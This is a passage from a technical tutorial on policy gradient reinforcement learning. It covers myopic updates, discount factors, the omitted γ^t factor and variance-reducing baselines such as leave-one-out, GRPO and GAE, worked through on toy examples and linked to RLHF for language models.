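With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 9.6 for 10 remaining steps and 63.4 for 100. Suppose that, in some state, a left push leads to 10 more steps and a right push to 100, and a sigmoid policy chooses each with probability 0.5. The average update towards right is then 0.25 × (63.4 − 9.6), or about 13.5, while the average myopic update is 0.25 × (1 − 1) = 0.

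Changing the reward to −1 for the step on which the pole falls and 0 for all others doesn't fix the myopic update. Only the last push then has a nonzero weight, and by that point either push may end the episode. If so, both actions have a reward of −1, and the expected update in that state is zero again. The mistake happened on an earlier step, which had a reward of 0 and so contributes nothing to the update.

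### Rewards that come only at the end

The same thing happens whenever a task gives its only reward at the end of the episode. Every earlier action has an immediate reward of 0, so its score contributes nothing to the update. In chess with a reward of +1 for a win, the myopic agent would learn only from the moves that deliver checkmate. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of a response, and a later section covers how training handles this.

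Nota and Thomas use a task in their proof that resembles the two-step example without the reward for the bait. The agent earns 1 only if it makes the right choice in both states, and each state has its own sigmoid parameter. The expected update for the first parameter is γ σ'(θ₁) σ(θ₂), where σ' is the slope of the sigmoid. With both parameters at zero and γ = 0.9, this equals 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1125. With γ = 0, the first parameter's expected update is zero, while the second's is still 0.125, so the agent learns the second choice but leaves the first at even odds.

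Longer tasks make this much worse. If an agent must get ten choices in a row right, each with two options, an untrained policy succeeds once in 1,024 episodes. Perfecting only the last choice raises the success rate to one in 512.

### When the immediate reward still helps

The myopic update isn't always useless, as θ_M shows. For a choice between actions a and b, its direction depends on the difference in immediate reward, r(a) − r(b). The correct direction depends on

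r(a) − r(b) + γ [V(after a) − V(after b)]

where V(after a) is the expected value of the state that follows a. The two directions agree unless the difference in future value has the opposite sign and is larger than the difference in immediate reward. In state S, with walk as a, the immediate difference is −1 and the future one is +1.35, so the direction flips. In M the future difference is zero.

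The immediate reward is therefore a useful guide only if the action changes the predicted reward of its own step, and actions with high immediate rewards usually lead to high rewards later.

A reward model for CartPole that favours an upright pole may partly satisfy these conditions. If it scores only the pole's angle before the push, the push can't affect its own score, and the expected update is zero, as with the constant reward. If it scores the state and the action together, it may learn to give high rewards to pushes that bring the cart back under a leaning pole. Such pushes help both now and later, so a myopic agent could learn to keep the pole up for a while.

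The cart's position is harder to control with immediate rewards. To move a balanced pole to the left, the agent must first push the cart to the right, so that the pole tips left and the cart can follow it. That first push lowers a score for uprightness, although it may keep the cart from reaching the edge of the track dozens of steps later. The return can credit the push with the extra steps gained by staying on the track.

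### A more accurate reward model doesn't fix it

The predicted rewards equalled the true ones in both examples, yet the myopic update favored the bait in the two-step example and favored no action in CartPole. Collecting more labels makes r̂_t a better estimate of r_t, but it can't make r_t equal to Q(s_t, a_t), which also depends on the dynamics and on the policy's later choices. This problem would not apply to a model trained to predict long-run advantages instead of rewards.

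Lambert lists the learned reward and the absence of state transitions as separate ways in which RLHF for language models departs from standard reinforcement learning. The toy setup uses a learned reward, but its actions still determine its next states, so it still needs the sum over later rewards.

A more accurate reward model can make the myopic agent worse. Suppose labellers compare only whole episodes of the two-step example. Their choices reveal the total reward for each episode, which is 1 for bait, 3 for walk and forward, and 0 for walk and back. A reward model that assigns 2 to walk, 1 to forward and −2 to back gives the same totals, so it fits the labels as well as the true rewards do. The myopic update for θ_S is then 0.25 × (2 − 1) = +0.25, and the agent learns to walk. Now add labels for single steps, where people prefer bait to walk. Training on these labels corrects the predicted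 reward for walk to 0, which changes the update to −0.25, and the agent learns to take the bait.

The return depends only slightly on how the model divides an episode's total among its steps. With the wrong division, the action value of walk is 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.55, compared with 1.35 under the true rewards. The update for θ_S is +0.1375 instead of +0.0875. Without discounting, the two updates would be identical.

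## What the discount factor changes

The immediate predicted reward (γ = 0) and the plain sum of rewards from that step onward (γ = 1) lie at the two ends of one scale. In the two-step example, the slope of the expected discounted return with respect to θ_S is

p(1 − p)(3γq − 1)

where 3γq is the action value of walk and 1 is that of bait. Walk beats bait only if 3γq exceeds 1. So γ must exceed 0.67 when q = 0.5, and 0.33 when the agent always goes forward in M.

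If γ is below 0.33, walking is never worthwhile, however skilled the agent becomes in M, and training leads to the bait just as the myopic update does. If γ is between 0.33 and 0.67, the untrained agent first learns to favor the bait but can recover. With γ = 0.5, for example, walk becomes the better action once q passes 0.67. Exact gradient updates lower p from 0.5 to about 0.47 while the agent is still learning to go forward, then raise it again.

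### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 200 at 0.995. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the returns therefore covered roughly 200 steps of future reward on the robots and 100 on the Atari games.

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight shrinks with delay. A reward that arrives one horizon later keeps more than a third of its weight, and one that arrives three horizons later keeps about a twentieth.

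Discounting is also exactly equivalent to a risk of stopping early. *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) describes how to convert a discounted problem into an equivalent undiscounted one by ending each episode with probability 1 − γ after every step. In the two-step example, an agent that walks would then reach M nine times in ten. If it always goes forward, it would collect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, which is the return for walk calculated earlier. If nothing else ended the episodes, they would last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

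In CartPole, the horizon determines which mistakes show up in the return. Suppose the reward is 1 per step, and one push leads to 100 more steps while another leads to 500. With γ = 0.9, the two returns differ by 0.0003. With γ = 0.99, they are 63.4 and 99.3, and with γ = 1, they are 100 and 500. An agent with γ = 0.9 can still learn to avoid a fall ten steps away, but it gets almost no signal about a slow drift towards the edge of the track.

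A long horizon makes learning slower. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) collects proofs and experiments on this for several families of algorithms, including policy gradients, and attributes the slowdown to the larger number of states over which reward information has to spread.

### Two reasons to discount

If someone discounts because later rewards matter less to them, the discounted return is their actual goal, and an agent that chooses the bait at γ = 0.3 has chosen correctly.

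Or the goal may be the undiscounted sum, with γ set below 1 only to make the gradient easier to estimate. This explanation fits the system of Christiano and colleagues better. They fitted the reward model to undiscounted sums over clips, so the labels did not require a discount of 0.99.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explicitly takes the second view. Its problem has no discount, and γ is a parameter of the algorithm, where it reduces variance but adds bias. To show where the bias comes from, the paper defines a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward l steps later, relative to the policy's average from the same state. The advantage is the sum of these responses, each multiplied by γ^l.

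In the untrained two-step example, the response for walk is −0.5 at delay 0, because walk gives a reward of 0 and the policy's average reward in S is 0.5. At delay 1 the response is +0.75, because walking raises the expected next reward from 0.75 to 1.5. The advantage of walk is therefore −0.5 + 0.75γ, which is positive only when γ is above about 0.67. Schulman and colleagues describe discounting as dropping responses at delays far beyond 1/(1 − γ). This does little harm if an action's effects fade before then, but a lot if its main effect comes later.

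The goal here is the undiscounted sum. The table gives the slope for θ_S at several values of γ, with the variance of a single-episode estimate.

| γ | Effective horizon | Expected slope for θ_S | Bias | Variance of one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.063 | −0.188 | 0.26 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 10 | +0.088 | −0.038 | 0.57 |
| 1 | unlimited | +0.125 | 0 | 0.67 |

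An average over N episodes has a mean squared error of bias² + variance/N. By this measure, γ = 0.9 gives a better estimate of the undiscounted slope than γ = 1 for batches of up to 70 episodes. The myopic estimate also beats the undiscounted one for batches of up to four episodes, even though it points the wrong way on average. A low error on each update therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right thing, because bias remains over many updates while noise tends to cancel. Schulman and colleagues call bias more pernicious than variance because it can lead to a policy that isn't a local optimum, even with unlimited samples.

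The variance in the table levels off because every episode ends within two steps, but in tasks that never end it keeps growing. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) studies such tasks with the GPOMDP algorithm, which keeps a running sum of score functions and multiplies it by a discount β at every step, so each reward gives more credit to recent actions than to old ones. Small values of β give low variance and high bias, and values near 1 give the reverse. If the effect of earlier states fades quickly, a small β can still give an accurate enough estimate. The companion paper, *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), cites a proof that the variance scales as 1/(1 − β)², the square of the effective horizon. Moving β from 0.9 to 0.99 would then multiply the variance by 100.

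*Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) uses a three-state problem small enough to compute the gradient exactly. A larger discount factor β made the gradient estimates noisier but left a smaller error once the algorithm had run long enough.

Some discounting also helps in larger experiments, even when the goal is undiscounted reward. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO has a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each state. They tried five discount factors in the critic, from 0.95 to 1, and scored the agents on undiscounted reward. The best discount factor was always below 1. Lower variance explains only part of this. Their further tests suggest that long-horizon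 values are also harder for a neural network to represent. Plain REINFORCE avoids this difficulty because it has no critic.

Training can also start with a short horizon and lengthen it by raising γ. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) proves that the error of the discounted approximation is at most proportional to 1 − γ, and that training converges to the optimal policy if γ rises fast enough.

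### The outer factor

The gradient derived earlier weights the action at step t by γ^t G_t. Both discounts make sense if an episode may stop early and γ is the probability that it continues at each step. The powers of γ inside G_t are then the probabilities that an episode that has reached step t continues to each later reward, and the outer factor γ^t is the probability that it reaches step t.

Most code runs every episode to its natural end and weights each action by G_t alone, without the outer factor γ^t. In the two-step example, this leaves the slope for θ_S unchanged, because γ^0 = 1, and makes the slope for θ_M 0.375 instead of 0.3375. Omitting the factor makes a larger difference in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, γ^t is about 0.05 at step 300 and below 0.01 from step 459 onward, so an agent trained with the factor would learn very little from the second half of a full CartPole episode.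 This is a good reason to leave it out when the goal is to keep the pole up for all 500 steps.

Omitting the outer factor biases the update if the goal is to maximize the discounted return. If the goal is to maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards, the correct outer factor is 1, and the bias comes from the discount inside G_t.

Even then, the outer factor may help. *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses episodes of limited length, where the discount is used only to reduce variance. It proves convergence guarantees for policy gradients with and without the outer factor (an additional discount on the score functions), and shows that including it reduces the bias.

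Thomas showed that several popular natural actor-critics, policy gradient methods that learn a value function and rescale the gradient, lacked the factor γ^t and so did not give the unbiased gradient estimates that their papers claimed. They give a state visited late in an episode as much influence as one visited early. He proved that for some tasks without episodes, these algorithms instead give unbiased gradient estimates for the average reward per step. This result doesn't carry over to CartPole, because every episode eventually ends and the long-run average covers only the state after termination. Thomas also derived versions with the missing factor, but he called them impractical and recommended them only when maximizing the discounted return is imperative.

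### An update that climbs no hill

Nota and Thomas proved that the update without the outer factor γ^t need not be the gradient of any function, and they kept this result when they corrected and clarified their paper in October 2026. So if γ^t is left out, there may be no new goal to identify and decide whether to accept.

Their proof uses a standard fact about second derivatives. If two slopes belong to the same function, the rate at which the first changes with the second parameter must equal the rate at which the second changes with the first parameter. In the two-step example, the update without the outer factor is

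F_S = p(1 − p)(3γq − 1)

F_M = 3p × q(1 − q)

F_S changes with θ_M at the rate 3γ p(1 − p) q(1 − q), and F_M changes with θ_S at the rate 3p(1 − p) q(1 − q). For the untrained policy, these rates are 0.169 and 0.1875. Because they differ, no function of θ_S and θ_M has F_S and F_M as its partial derivatives. Restoring the outer factor multiplies F_M by γ, which makes both rates 0.169.

Nota and Thomas show that the mismatch exists in their own two-state task, the one without a bait, for every γ below 1 and every setting of the parameters. It doesn't occur in one-step episodes, because the outer factor is always 1 there and leaving it out changes nothing.

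Their lemma, which the previous section used at γ = 0, also covers other values of γ. The update equals the gradient of the start state's value, plus 1 − γ times the gradient of the value of each later state that the agent visits. For θ_M this gives 0.3375 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The update treats later states as if they were also starting points, but leaves out how the policy affects which of them the agent reaches. The later states' terms have full weight at γ = 0 and little weight when γ is near 1.

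Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, including PPO, to see how common the omission is. All eight left out the outer factor, and only one of the papers said so. Two of the papers made false claims about the gradient. For example, the paper on A3C, which trains several agents in parallel, claimed that the score function times the discounted return is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected return.

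In the October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas caution that the theorem does not apply directly to each of the eight algorithms, because they also differ in how they sample data and in what else they add to the update. An update can also increase an objective without being its gradient. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice and regard the precise reason as an open question.

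### When states share a parameter

The omission is most harmful in a second example by Nota and Thomas, which sets γ = 0. The agent has two actions, a₁ and a₂, and passes through the same first two states in every episode. In the first state, a₁ gives a reward of +1 and a₂ gives −1. In the second, a₁ gives −2 and leads to a reward of +100 on the next step, while a₂ gives +2 and leads to −100. Always choosing a₁ is best whether γ is 0 or 1, since it gives both the highest first reward and the highest total.

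A single parameter θ controls the policy in every state, with p = σ(θ) as the probability of a₁. Each state contributes p(1 − p) times the difference between the immediate rewards for a₁ and a₂. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) and the second −4p(1 − p). The final reward is the same whichever action the agent takes on that last step, so it contributes nothing. The expected update is

2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p)

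This is negative for every p, so p falls towards 0. The expected undiscounted return, 198p − 99, falls from 0 at p = 0.5 to −99, the worst possible value. The first reward, the only one that counts in the discounted objective at γ = 0, falls to −1, also the worst possible value.

With γ = 0 and no outer factor, REINFORCE multiplies each score by the reward for its own step, which gives the myopic update. A toy RLHF agent that used immediate predicted rewards would make exactly this update, even with a perfect reward model. With the outer factor, only the first state would count at γ = 0, so the update would be +2p(1 − p) and the agent would end up with a return of 99.

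This example needs a discount factor below 0.01, because with discounted returns and no outer factor, the expected update is p(1 − p)(200γ − 2), which is positive for any larger γ. According to Nota and Thomas, similar examples exist for discount factors of 0.99 or higher if the episodes are long enough. They also argue that states share parameters whenever the agent can't tell them apart or a neural network computes the policy, so the shared parameter in the example isn't contrived.

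### Why separate parameters are safer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable result in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. They prove that for tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state, updates without the outer factor converge to the best possible discounted return for any 0 ≤ γ < 1. The proof concerns exact expected updates, without sampling noise, and assumes that an episode can start in any nonterminal state.

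The two results are compatible because the outer factor changes how much weight each state gets but never makes that weight negative. If a state has its own parameters, a different weight makes them move faster or slower in the same direction. If several states share a parameter and their updates push it in opposite directions, the weights determine which way it moves. In the shared-parameter example, the correct weights at γ = 0 are 1 for the first state and 0 for the second. Without the outer factor, both weights are 1, and the second state's update outweighs the first's.

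Even with separate parameters, that agent would learn the greedy policy at γ = 0, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. It would choose a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the second, and collect 1 + 2 − 100 = −97. The theorem guarantees nothing more at γ = 0, because the discounted return is then just the first reward.

The myopic agent in the two-step example also moves toward the greedy policy. It too has separate parameters, but it always starts in S, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Convergence is reassuring only if γ is large enough for the discounted optimum to be a good policy.

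For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the update directions with and without the outer factor. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ and grows with the square of the episode length. For episodes of up to 500 steps, it is weaker than a trivial limit on the size of the two gradients unless γ is above about 0.998. The bound therefore explains why the difference vanishes as γ approaches 1, but gives little assurance that it is small for CartPole at γ = 0.99.

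### Restoring the factor in practice

Zhang and colleagues put the outer factor back into PPO and called the result DisPPO. They compared it with ordinary PPO on 12 tasks, each a combination of a simulated robot and a discount factor. They scored the agents on the discounted return, the objective for which DisPPO has the correct weights, and ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12 tasks.

They suspected that the late steps of an episode, which DisPPO almost ignores, help the network learn useful features. To test this, they built a third version, AuxPPO, which adds a second policy output to the same network. The late steps trained mainly this second output, which never controlled the robot. The late steps could therefore help the acting policy only through the layers the two outputs shared. AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all 8 of those tasks and roughly matched PPO in 5 of them.

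The researchers then made late steps misleading by reversing the sign of every reward once γ^t fell below 0.05, which takes 29 steps at γ = 0.9. The discounted return barely depends on those steps, but PPO gives them full weight when it updates the policy. Both DisPPO and AuxPPO beat PPO by a large margin in 10 of the 12 tasks. So leaving out γ^t amounts to assuming that late steps are as informative as early ones, which is true of a walking robot but not of a task that changes partway through.

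Wang and colleagues also compared the two updates using neural networks on two small grid tasks and on Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing up to a target height. The learning curves generally became more alike as γ approached 1. At smaller discount factors, the version without γ^t often learned faster, although on one of the grids the version with γ^t improved faster at first in some settings.

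The bias can also be corrected without multiplying by γ^t. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes a method that keeps the undiscounted state sampling of existing algorithms and adds a term to correct for the difference in distribution. According to Wang and colleagues, the method is aimed at tasks that never end. It has lower variance than weighting by γ^t but requires training an additional network.

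A toy policy with one parameter per state shares no layers or parameters between states. Late steps therefore can't improve its features in the way Zhang and colleagues describe, and the wrong weights on one state's steps can't push another state's parameter in the wrong direction. For such a policy, leaving out γ^t mostly changes how fast the policy learns in each state, while the γ inside the return can change which action it learns.

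## Variance and baselines

A larger γ gives future rewards more weight in the return, which also adds noise from chance events that the action did not cause. The immediate predicted reward fluctuates much less, but in many tasks it is wrong on average. Practical versions of REINFORCE therefore keep the return and subtract a baseline from it, which reduces the noise without changing the average update.

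### Where the noise comes from

When the agent in the two-step example walks, its return is 2.7 if it then goes forward and 0 if it goes back. REINFORCE therefore makes walking much more likely in the first case and leaves its probability unchanged in the second, even though only the randomly chosen second action differs.

Longer episodes contain more random events. Schulman and colleagues explain that variance grows with the time horizon because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later actions. If 500 later rewards varied independently, each with a variance of 1, their sum would have a variance of 500. Discounting with γ = 0.99 would cut this to about 50, which is still much higher than the variance of a single reward.

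The three possible episodes in the two-step example give estimates of −0.5, +1.35 and 0 for θ_S, with a mean of +0.0875. The mean of the squares is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.8225 = 0.581, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.573. The standard deviation is 0.76, almost nine times the slope of +0.0875 that REINFORCE estimates.

With immediate rewards, the estimate is −0.5 after bait and 0 after walk, with a mean of −0.25 and a variance of only 0.0625. The agent must average over 75 episodes with returns before the typical error from noise falls to the size of the mean, but needs only one episode with immediate rewards. Using immediate rewards therefore gives a less noisy estimate, but it estimates the wrong quantity.

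The variance of 0.573 has two parts. If the agent knew the action values and used 1.35 after every walk, its estimate would be −0.5 after bait and +0.675 after walk, with a variance of 0.345. The remaining 0.228 comes from the later choice between forward and back. A baseline can remove the 0.345 but not the 0.228, which requires a different method.

### Subtracting a baseline

Williams's original update already multiplies the score by r − b instead of r. With returns, the weight becomes G_t − b(s_t), where b may differ from state to state. The mean of the update stays the same because the score averages to zero in every state, and b(s) is the same for every action:

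Σ_a π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) × 0 = 0

Earlier rewards dropped out of the return for the same reason. According to Schulman and colleagues, the baseline may depend on anything that happened before the agent chose a_t, including earlier states and actions. If it depended on a_t, it could change the mean of the gradient estimate. For example, if b = G_t, every weight would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

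The usual baseline is the state value, V(s), which makes the expected weight equal to the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). For the untrained policy, V(S) is 1.175, the expected return from the start. The table gives the estimates for θ_S with this baseline, with none, and with one twice as large.

| Episode | Probability | b = 0 | b = 1.175 | b = 2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bait | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.0875 | +0.675 |
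| walk, forward | 0.25 | +1.35 | +0.7625 | +0.175 |
| walk, back | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5875 | −1.175 |
| Mean | | +0.0875 | +0.0875 | +0.0875 |
| Variance | | 0.573 | 0.228 | 0.573 |

Without a baseline, every episode in which the agent chooses bait makes bait more likely, because the return of 1 is positive. Subtracting V(S) reverses this, because 1 is below the average return from S. The variance falls to 0.228, which is the part that comes from the later choice in M. The noise now falls to the size of the slope after about 30 episodes instead of 75.

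In M, the value is 1.5, so forward has a weight of +1.5 and back has a weight of −1.5. Multiplying each weight by its score (+0.5 for forward, −0.5 for back) and by the outer factor of 0.9 gives +0.675 in both cases. The agent therefore learns as much about M from an episode that ends with back as from one that ends with forward. Without a baseline, it learned nothing about M from an episode that ended with back.

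The baseline doesn't need to be exact. For the untrained policy, the variance for θ_S is

0.228 + 0.25 (b − 1.175)²

so a rough guess of b = 1 already gives 0.235. Only a baseline below 0 or above 2.35 is worse than none.

### The baseline with the least variance

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, include a short derivation of the best baseline for reducing variance. Write g for the score function ∇ log π(a|s) and ‖g‖² for the sum of the squares of its components. In a given state, the variance of the estimate is

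E[(G − b)² ‖g‖²] − ‖E[(G − b) g]‖²

The last term doesn't depend on b, because the baseline leaves the mean unchanged. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives −2 E[G ‖g‖²] + 2b E[‖g‖²] = 0, and so

b* = E[G ‖g‖²] / E[‖g‖²]

This is an average of the returns in which actions with large scores count for more. It equals V(s) only if the return and the squared size of the score are uncorrelated. This holds in the two-step example at p = 0.5, where both actions in S have a score of the same size. At other values of p, the formula works out to

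b* = (1 − p) Q(S, walk) + p Q(S, bait)

which is V(S) with the two probabilities swapped. A rare action has a large score, so the noise is smallest when the baseline is close to that action's value.

Suppose the agent walks with p = 0.9 while q stays at 0.5. Then V(S) = 1.315 and b* = 1.035. The variance is 0.113 without a baseline, 0.023 with V(S) and 0.016 with b*. Most of the reduction in variance comes from having any sensible baseline. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shrinking the Variance* that b* requires the size of the score for each sample, which typically takes a lot of computation in a large model. Most methods therefore use an estimate of V.

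As training makes good actions more likely, their scores shrink, so high returns go with small scores. According to Chung and colleagues, V(s) is therefore typically higher than b*. This is useful for reasons unrelated to variance.

### Estimating the baseline

The agent doesn't know V, so it has to estimate it. The simplest estimate is a running mean of the returns from past episodes. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied REINFORCE to language models in *Back to Basics* and described the average of all rewards so far as a strong choice that adds no parameters. The running mean can't depend on the current action because it uses only earlier episodes.

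A single running mean suits tasks where every return is measured from a similar state. But in CartPole, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the return is about 99 at the start of a 500-step episode and 9.6 when ten steps remain. A constant baseline of 60 would give each of the last 91 pushes a negative weight, however good it was. The update would still be correct on average, but with considerable noise. The two-step example has only two states, so the agent can keep a separate running mean for each.

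With too many states to list, the agent can train a critic, as PPO does, to predict the return from the state. The critic minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the observed return. For any guess b in a state s,

E[(G − b)²] = Var(G) + (b − V(s))²

so the best prediction is V(s), and the randomness of individual returns doesn't change where the minimum lies. The critic costs memory and has settings of its own to tune. If it serves only as a baseline, though, its errors add variance and no bias.

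Batch standardisation avoids a second network. The program collects the returns in a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This adds a small bias, because each return is part of the mean that the program subtracts from it. With one return from each of N episodes,

G_i − (mean of all N) = ((N − 1)/N) × (G_i − mean of the other N − 1)

Subtracting the mean return of the other episodes doesn't bias the update, so subtracting the mean of the whole batch multiplies the expected update by (N − 1)/N without changing its direction. At N = 10, the update is 10% too small, which a larger step size can offset. If the program pools the returns from all steps of an episode, subtracting the mean no longer just scales the expected update, because an action also affects the later returns in its own episode.

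Dividing by the standard deviation can do more harm in small batches. With two episodes of different return, the standardised returns are +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap. In the two-step example, "walk, forward" beats "bait" as often as "bait" beats "walk, back". These two kinds of pair push θ_S equally hard in opposite directions, so the expected update is zero instead of positive. With three episodes, the expected update is +0.013, compared with a limit of +0.090 for very large batches. At 100 episodes, the bias is about 1%.

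### Several samples from the same start

Leaving a sample's own return out of the mean removes the bias. Suppose the agent runs k episodes from the same start state, or a language model writes k responses to the same prompt. Write R_i for the total reward of sample i, and g_i for its score, which for a language model is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response. The leave-one-out estimate is

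(1/k) Σ_i [R_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_(j≠i) R_j] g_i

Lambert and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both explain that this baseline is unbiased because the samples are independent, so the average reward of the other samples carries no information about the choices made in sample i. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the method does not require keeping a critic in memory.

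In a batch of four episodes of the two-step example with returns 1, 1, 2.7 and 0, the baseline for the return of 2.7 is the mean of the other three, 0.67, and the baseline for the return of 0 is 1.57. Over many batches, the variance of the estimate for θ_S is 0.077, compared with 0.143 without a baseline and 0.057 with the exact V(S) as the baseline. With four samples, the leave-one-out mean achieves about three quarters of the reduction from using the exact V(S).

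Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training reasoning models, instead subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Citing earlier work, Zeng and colleagues report that this division biases the objective without improving results, and they leave it out of their main experiments.

Their own method addresses the small size of the groups. Generating responses is expensive, so training runs often use 16 or fewer per prompt, and a mean over so few rewards is itself noisy. The mean over all prompts in the batch is less noisy, but it is too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. Zeng and colleagues mix the two:

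b = (1 − w) × (mean of the other responses to this prompt) + w × (mean over the other prompts)

The idea comes from a result in statistics by Stein, who showed that when estimating three or more means at once, pulling them all towards a common value can reduce the total error. With n prompts and m responses to each, the best weight is

w = ((n − 1)/n) × v/(v + s)

Here v is the average variance of rewards within a prompt, divided by m − 1, and s is the variance of the true mean reward between prompts. For example, suppose rewards are 0 or 1, half of all responses succeed, and s = 0.09. The average variance within a prompt is then 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. With 64 prompts, w is about 0.37 for four responses per prompt and 0.10 for sixteen. The baseline is a biased estimate of the prompt's value, but the gradient remains unbiased because the baseline still doesn't depend on the response it helps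 to score. The program estimates v and s from the other prompts to preserve this independence.

This shrinkage baseline lowered the variance of the gradient by between 11.2% and 67.1% in four training runs, compared with the plain leave-one-out mean. Zeng and colleagues also tested it with a learned reward model, which is closer to the toy setup. The shrinkage baseline raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter language model on three benchmarks, from 55.3% to 56.7%, from 5.6% to 7.4% and from 20.2% to 23.4%. On school mathematics problems, a smaller model scored between 0.4 and 0.9 points higher with this baseline than with the next best one, averaged over five runs. These gains are modest, as one would expect if the leave-one-out mean already removes most of the avoidable noise.

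*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) generates one response per prompt instead of a group. Its baseline is a running estimate of each prompt's success rate, like the running mean for each state in the toy example. The program stores counts of successes and failures, and multiplies both by a number between 0.875 and 0.96 before adding each new result, so the estimate covers roughly the last 8 to 25 results. The multiplier is smaller when the policy has changed more since the prompt was last used, which makes old results fade faster. The weight uses the estimate from before the latest result, so the baseline is independent of the current response. The program then standardises the weights over the whole batch.

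One reason for this design is that a group gives no signal when all its responses have the same reward, since every reward then equals the mean. In Xu and Ding's run with GRPO, the share of samples in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each method and tested it on five sets of competition problems. When they scored the most common of 32 answers to each problem, accuracy was 63.8% with their method and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%.

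Xu and Ding's baseline cut the variance of the weights by nearly half compared with raw rewards, and removing it caused a severe drop in performance. But their method also chooses prompts with uncertain outcomes more often, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference from GRPO. They describe V as the baseline that minimizes variance, which is true only when the reward and the size of the score are uncorrelated.

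### Generalized advantage estimation

After subtracting V(S), the agent still has a variance of 0.228 from the later choice in M. To remove it, the agent has to replace the rewards it happened to receive with a prediction of what it receives on average. The critic can supply this prediction. After one step, the agent knows its reward r_t and the next state, and it can use V for the rest:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

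This is the temporal-difference residual, with V equal to zero after the episode ends. If V is exact, the residual's average for a given state and action is the advantage. In the two-step example, V(S) = 1.175 and V(M) = 1.5, so the residual is 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.175 = +0.175 for walk and 1 − 1.175 = −0.175 for bait. Both actions give a gradient estimate of +0.0875 for θ_S, so the variance is zero.

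The agent can also wait longer before switching to the prediction. After two steps, the estimate of the advantage is r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² V(s_(t+2)) − V(s_t), and so on for any number of steps. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages these estimates, giving the k-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + ...

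At λ = 1, the values of all later states cancel and leave G_t − V(s_t), the return minus a baseline. At λ = 0, only δ_t remains. With the exact V, the variance for θ_S in the two-step example is 0.228λ², and the mean is +0.0875 for every λ.

With λ = 0, the update uses only one observed reward, as the myopic update does, but δ_t also contains γV(s_(t+1)), the predicted value of everything after the next step. Walk has an immediate reward of 0, and its residual is positive only because V(M) is high. Schulman and colleagues describe the residual as a reshaped reward that leaves every action's advantage unchanged but reflects the action's consequences earlier.

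The critic has to be accurate for this to work. If it outputs 0 for every state, as an untrained one might, δ_t equals r_t and the weight is the return with a discount of γλ instead of γ. At λ = 0, this gives exactly the myopic update. Suppose a partly trained critic estimates V(M) as 0.5 instead of 1.5. The expected update for θ_S is then −0.1375 at λ = 0, which points towards the bait, but +0.065 at λ = 0.9 and the correct +0.0875 at λ = 1. In this example, the bias from the critic's error is proportional to 1 − λ.

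Lowering γ or λ reduces variance but can add bias. Lowering λ adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 biases the estimate of the undiscounted gradient even with a perfect critic. Schulman and colleagues found in their experiments that the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

The best λ also depends on how noisy the task is. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model using PPO with four values of λ from 0 to 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible words, so its gradients are stable and reducing variance further isn't worth the added bias. A toy policy that starts with equal probabilities for every action lacks this advantage, so the result is weak evidence about the best λ for CartPole.

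### Centring the immediate reward

A baseline can't correct the bias in the myopic update. Subtracting one from r̂_t leaves the expected update unchanged, by the same proof as for returns.

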